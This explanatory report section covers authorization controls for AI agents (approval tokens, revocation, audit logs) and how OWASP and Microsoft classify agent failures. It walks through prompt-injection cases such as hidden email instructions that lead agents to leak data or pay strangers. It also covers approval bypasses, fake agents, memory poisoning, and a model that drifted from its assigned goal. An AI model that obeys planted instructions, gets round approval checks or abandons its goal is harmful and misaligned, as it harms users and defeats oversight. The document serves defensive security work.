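These figures describe what is possible in particular versions of the products, not how likely it is. If the team missed a way to produce an outcome, more outcomes could be possible than it counted, and the groups could be smaller. The team also found ways to bypass the review of individual commands in Codex and OpenCode, and reported them privately to the developers in September 2026. Lists of forbidden commands seem to be generally weak. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, of which 69.0–98.6% were easy to bypass, depending on the method.

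### Human approval

An approval protects the user only if it applies to the exact action the approver saw. In Muruaga's design, the gateway scores each action for how hard it would be to reverse, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is. If the weighted sum of these scores exceeds a threshold, the agent needs an approval token. The token works once and contains a hash of the action, its target and its arguments, so an agent with approval to pay a supplier could not use the token to pay someone else.

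Approval takes people's time and attention. In its default mode, Gemini CLI needed the user's confirmation for 473 of its 552 possible outcomes. Rashidi describes a review of 290 reports of agents misusing files, which found that people often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and constantly approving its actions. Chen and colleagues note, citing Anthropic, that people accept most permission prompts. Chen and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a reviewer who approves everything from a careful one. The simulated approver in Muruaga's tests restored about five percentage points of completed tasks, but the tests did not measure whether a real person would notice an attack.

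A higher threshold leads to fewer prompts, and perhaps to more careful answers, but lets more actions through unseen.

### Revocation down a chain

When a user withdraws an agent's authority, the tokens the agent has passed on must stop working too. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does this by checking at every call whether anyone has revoked the token or any token it came from. In the tests, it refused a token whose parent had been revoked. But no tool call can go ahead without the broker, so an outage would stop every agent. Services would also lose the main advantage of macaroons and Biscuits, which is that services can check these tokens without contacting anyone.

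Automatic revocation helps when people forget to withdraw an agent's authority. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that cancels an agent's permission as soon as the subtask it was granted for is finished.

Cancelling an agent's tokens is not enough if the agent has already used them to obtain something new. Suppose an agent rents a server and receives an administrator's password for it. Revoking the token used to pay for the server does not disable the password, and refunding the payment may not either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose sending such a password to a broker instead of the agent. The broker checks what the password actually permits and whether that fits the task. If it does, the agent receives a reference that it can use only through the broker. The broker checks the reference again at each use, so the reference stops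 working once someone revokes the authority behind it.

In tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang, who both have ties to the company Accentrust, chose the sequences themselves. The design requires providers to supply reliable information about what a new resource can do, and it excludes any service that would give the agent the raw credential with no other way to control its use.

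Revocation only affects future actions. It can't recover a payment or a document that an agent has already sent.

### Audit logs

An audit log should show who did what, and on whose authority, even if an intruder later tries to alter it. Before each action, Muruaga's gateway logs the agent, its scope, the arguments and the decision. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone changes or removes an entry in the middle, the hashes no longer match.

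This method cannot detect the removal of the most recent entries, which an intruder would most want to delete, because the remaining entries still match. An operator can expose such a deletion by regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot reach, or prevent it by using storage that does not allow deletion.

The gateway does not act when it cannot reach the log. This guarantees a record of every action, but a log failure stops all work. The six checks together took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. This excludes the time needed to send data over a network or write it to the log's storage, so a real system would be slower.

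Even a complete log may not explain why an agent acted. To find the email that led to the stranger's payment, an investigator would also need a record of what the agents had read.

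## How the failures are classified

After tracing the stranger's payment back to an email, an investigator still has to classify the failure. OWASP and Microsoft have each published categories for such failures, but the category often depends on which step of the attack the investigator looks at. In this attack, the orchestrator adopted an outsider's goal, a payment credential was used for someone with no right to it, and one agent accepted another's instruction without question.

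### The OWASP list

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, lists what OWASP (2025) considers the most critical security risks for agents. The entries are labeled ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list.

ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attackers who manipulate an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways", according to the definition quoted in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a commentary by a member of the list's review board. Attackers can use prompts, misleading tool outputs, malicious files, messages between agents and poisoned data. In the presentation *Agentic Security* (2026), Sotiropoulos, one of the list's leaders, gives the example of a user who asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an email thread. The thread contains a hidden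 request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, which Copilot sends outside the company.

The words "decision pathways" make this entry broader than its name. In control-flow hijacking, the orchestrator runs the attacker's code while still trying to open the user's file, so its goal stays the same and only its choice of next step changes. In its press release, OWASP calls the entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking", which describes that case better.

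ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers attackers who exploit trust and delegation between agents to gain access or get around controls. Resilient Cyber names three of the examples in the OWASP document, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's glossary entry, lists the same three and two more:

- **Unscoped privilege inheritance:** a powerful agent gives a sub-agent all its access for a narrow job.
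- **Memory-based privilege retention:** an agent keeps credentials that someone misuses in a later session. The training company SecureFlag describes an IT agent that stores login credentials during maintenance. Another user then gets it to create an administrator account with them.
- **Cross-agent trust exploitation:** an agent with few privileges passes a plausible instruction to a more powerful one.
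- **Time of check to time of use:** the system checks an agent's authorization when a workflow starts, but the authorization no longer holds when the agent acts.
- **Synthetic identity injection:** an attacker registers a fake agent under a name such as "Admin Helper", and others trust it.

Resilient Cyber and PointGuard AI both label the third example "confused deputy", but Sotiropoulos uses the term for a different failure. In his example, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a hand-off, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private code repository or make it public. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which was meant to have its licence, this agent was never meant to have the token. Keeping the token out of the hand-off would prevent the attack, but it wouldn't protect a deputy that needs its authority for everyday work.

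ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, applies when exchanges between agents "lack proper authentication, integrity, or semantic validation". Semantic validation means checking whether a message's content makes sense for the task. Resilient Cyber's examples from the document include intercepting unencrypted messages, altering them, replaying old messages that delegate work, and misdirecting agents that are looking for others to work with. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description, and other agents begin sending instructions to the fake one.

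### How OWASP compiled the list

The list is based on expert judgement informed by incidents. According to OWASP's press release, the research and review took more than a year and had input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. A review board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute then assessed the result. Sotiropoulos says the method used real incidents and exploits "integrated with expert views", along with a large public consultation.

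None of these accounts describes a count of how often each failure occurs, so Agent Goal Hijack's position at the top is not evidence that it is the most common or most damaging failure.

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) state that the ten risks "are not theoretical" and name an incident or exploit for six of them. They name none for Identity and Privilege Abuse or Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, although they mention leaked credentials in general terms. Tal Skverer of Astrix Security, a supporter quoted in the press release, welcomed the list but noted that agents in production were still at an early stage. When the list launched, the evidence for the entries on delegation was thinner than the post suggests, though several of the cases described earlier have since become public.

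### Microsoft's two editions

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published its first taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. The team applied failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working through how a system could fail and what would follow, to existing systems and to ones they expected in future. The taxonomy covers both safety and security, and separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. The new failures include agent impersonation, and the older ones include memory poisoning and cross-domain prompt injection, which is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.

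Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the second edition, from June 2026, which added seven categories after a year of tests on deployed systems. Two of them resemble OWASP's entries but are narrower:

- **Goal Hijacking** covers instructions that look like part of the legitimate task but silently redirect the agent's final goal, without the attacker fully compromising the agent. Microsoft added it because the first edition did not clearly separate how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants it to do.
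- **Inter-Agent Trust Escalation** covers a compromised agent that claims a false identity or exaggerates its permissions to an orchestrator that does not check.

The other five are supply chain compromise, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, session context contamination, abuse of MCP and plugins, and disclosure of an agent's capabilities.

This edition has more evidence behind it than the first because the team observed the failures in working systems. Its testers exploited bypasses of human approval most consistently, at "very high frequency". The post gives no numbers, and skilled testers choose attacks differently from criminals, so the finding is better evidence of what is possible than of what is common. OWASP's closest entry, on exploiting people's trust in agents, is ninth on its list.

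Agreement between the two schemes is weak confirmation because they share people and sources. Microsoft reports that two members of its red team, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, sat on OWASP's review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents.

### What each scheme sorts by

OWASP's list does not sort failures by a single principle. ASI01 describes the effect on the agent, ASI03 the authority abused, and ASI07 the channel between agents. Other entries concern a component, such as memory, or how harm spreads. One attack can affect an agent's goal, authority and messages at once, so the categories inevitably overlap.

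Microsoft broadly divides failures by whether they concern safety or security and whether they are new or existing, not by the attacker's method or the component that failed. Its individual categories mix criteria as much as OWASP's do. MCP and plugin abuse is defined by a component, visual attacks by a method, and goal hijacking by an aim. Neither scheme sorts mainly by the final harm, such as lost money or leaked data.

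MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's behaviour, grouping techniques under tactics, which are intermediate aims such as gaining initial access or stealing data. In 2020, Microsoft worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations on ATLAS's predecessor, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025).

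The same name can also mean different things in different schemes. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that "Goal Hijacking" in the first version of the company's taxonomy covered prompt injection. The second version merges that category with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and adds a separate category for failures of autonomy, such as an agent replacing its own goal. A count of "goal hijacking" incidents under one scheme therefore can't be compared with a count under another.

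### The cases under both schemes

The table applies the published definitions to cases from earlier sections. The classifications are not official OWASP or Microsoft ones. The Microsoft column draws on the 14 failure modes in Microsoft's 2026 post, and a dash means none fits closely.

| Case | OWASP | Microsoft | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice payment | ASI01 Goal Hijack; ASI02 Tool Misuse or ASI03 Privilege Abuse | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking | The orchestrator treated an email as work to assign |
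| Control-flow hijacking | ASI01 Goal Hijack; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Cross-domain prompt injection; flow manipulation | The orchestrator believed a false error message |
| Chained skills | ASI04 Supply Chain; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Supply chain compromise; session context contamination | The agent loaded hostile skills |
| False memory about a user | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Cross-domain prompt injection; memory poisoning | The assistant stored a stranger's text as the user's preference |
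| ServiceNow agent discovery | ASI01 Goal Hijack; ASI03 Privilege Abuse; ASI07 Inter-Agent Communication | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking | An agent followed instructions in a ticket |
| Session smuggling | ASI01 Goal Hijack; ASI07 Inter-Agent Communication | Goal hijacking; capability disclosure | The client trusted a malicious agent's extra messages |
| Poisoned agent card | ASI01 Goal Hijack; ASI04 Supply Chain | Supply chain compromise | The host put the card's text in its model's prompt |
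| BodySnatcher | ASI03 Privilege Abuse | Bypass of human approval | The platform accepted an email address as proof of identity |
| Drift token theft | ASI03 Privilege Abuse, loosely | – | Intruders got into the supplier's development platform |
| Inherited goal drift | ASI08 Cascading Failures; ASI10 Rogue Agents | – | An earlier model drifted from its assigned goal |

The ServiceNow case fits two OWASP entries fully and a third, ASI07, in part. The first agent's task changed from sorting a ticket to copying a protected one (ASI01), and a second agent then used the administrator's privileges for someone who lacked them (ASI03). ASI07's definition lists three protections, and the system lacked only the last, a check on whether the request made sense. Both agents were genuine, and nobody forged or altered a message between them.

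The classification affects the choice of remedy. A team that filed the case under ASI07 might start by signing and encrypting messages, which would not stop the attack. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* could lead to a similar mistake because it lists ServiceNow among three systems with the "same failure pattern" in a discussion of unverified hand-offs between agents.

The ServiceNow case does not fit Microsoft's definition of Inter-Agent Trust Escalation, because neither agent lied about its identity or permissions. The red team's remedy for that category is to require proof of identity in every message, which would have the same weakness as signing.

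The invoice payment is hard to classify because it is unclear whose permissions count. OWASP uses ASI02 when an agent stays within its authorized privileges but uses a tool in an unsafe or unintended way. The finance sub-agent's valid payment credential suggests ASI02, but the user had delegated only reading, which suggests ASI03. SecureFlag uses ASI03 for a nearly identical scenario in which an email-sorting agent forwards a believable message to a finance agent, which makes a fraudulent payment. Sotiropoulos's Copilot example, under ASI01, also begins with an instruction in an email. It differs from SecureFlag's example mainly in that no second agent carries out the harmful act.

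BodySnatcher and the Drift theft fit the categories less well because the decisive failures happened outside any agent. ASI03 covers the result of BodySnatcher, which gave an outsider an administrator's powers, but the examples in ASI03 concern authority that passes between agents and sessions. Microsoft's category for bypassing human approval covers only the part of BodySnatcher where the attacker approved actions blindly, which came after the faulty login.

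Inherited goal drift had no attacker, so ASI01 does not apply. ASI10, Rogue Agents, fits reasonably well because Sotiropoulos includes gradual drift in behaviour among its causes. But the name suggests an agent acting against its owners, which exaggerates what a model did when it copied its predecessor's investments.

### Reporting, fixing and the order of events

Shared categories help organisations compare reports and find existing advice. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes a crosswalk from 51 vulnerabilities in four lists to established security, governance and compliance frameworks. A company that records a failure as ASI03 can look up the controls it may already have for accounts and permissions, and assign the repair to the staff who manage them. A supply chain failure would more likely go to the staff who approve outside software.

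Testers can also use the categories to find what they have missed. Microsoft recommends adding its seven new ones to every red team's list of tests, but describes the taxonomy as a tool for thinking about threats, "not a compliance checklist". A company could test each category separately and still miss an attack that combines several. *Delegation Without Trust* uses its four threats for a more specific purpose, to work out what software must enforce.

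A category doesn't show at which stage of an attack the failure occurred. The ServiceNow case and BodySnatcher both let an attacker use an administrator's privileges, so both can appear in a report as ASI03. Better resistance to planted instructions might have prevented the first attack but not the second, in which the login check failed before any agent acted.

PointGuard AI notes that ASI03 often follows from prompt injection. If a company files each incident under its most serious consequence, its statistics could show many abuses of privilege and few injections, even if injection started most of the incidents. The company might then spend money only on permissions. Filing each incident under its first failure would instead hide the excessive permissions that allowed a misleading email to cause a loss.

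Microsoft's tests show why the early steps of an attack should be recorded. In many of the most damaging attacks, testers first got an agent to reveal details of its tools or design, often just by asking. Some attacks planted instructions in an agent's memory for use in later sessions. Others escalated through small steps that each looked normal alone. Most of the systems had no way to analyse behaviour across a whole session.

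An incident report can keep this information by listing several categories in order, with the agent and credential involved at each step. For the ServiceNow case, it would list ASI01 for the first agent and ASI03 for the second. MITRE ATLAS tactics can serve a similar purpose because they describe the attacker's goal at each stage, though an investigator still has to reconstruct the sequence from the logs.
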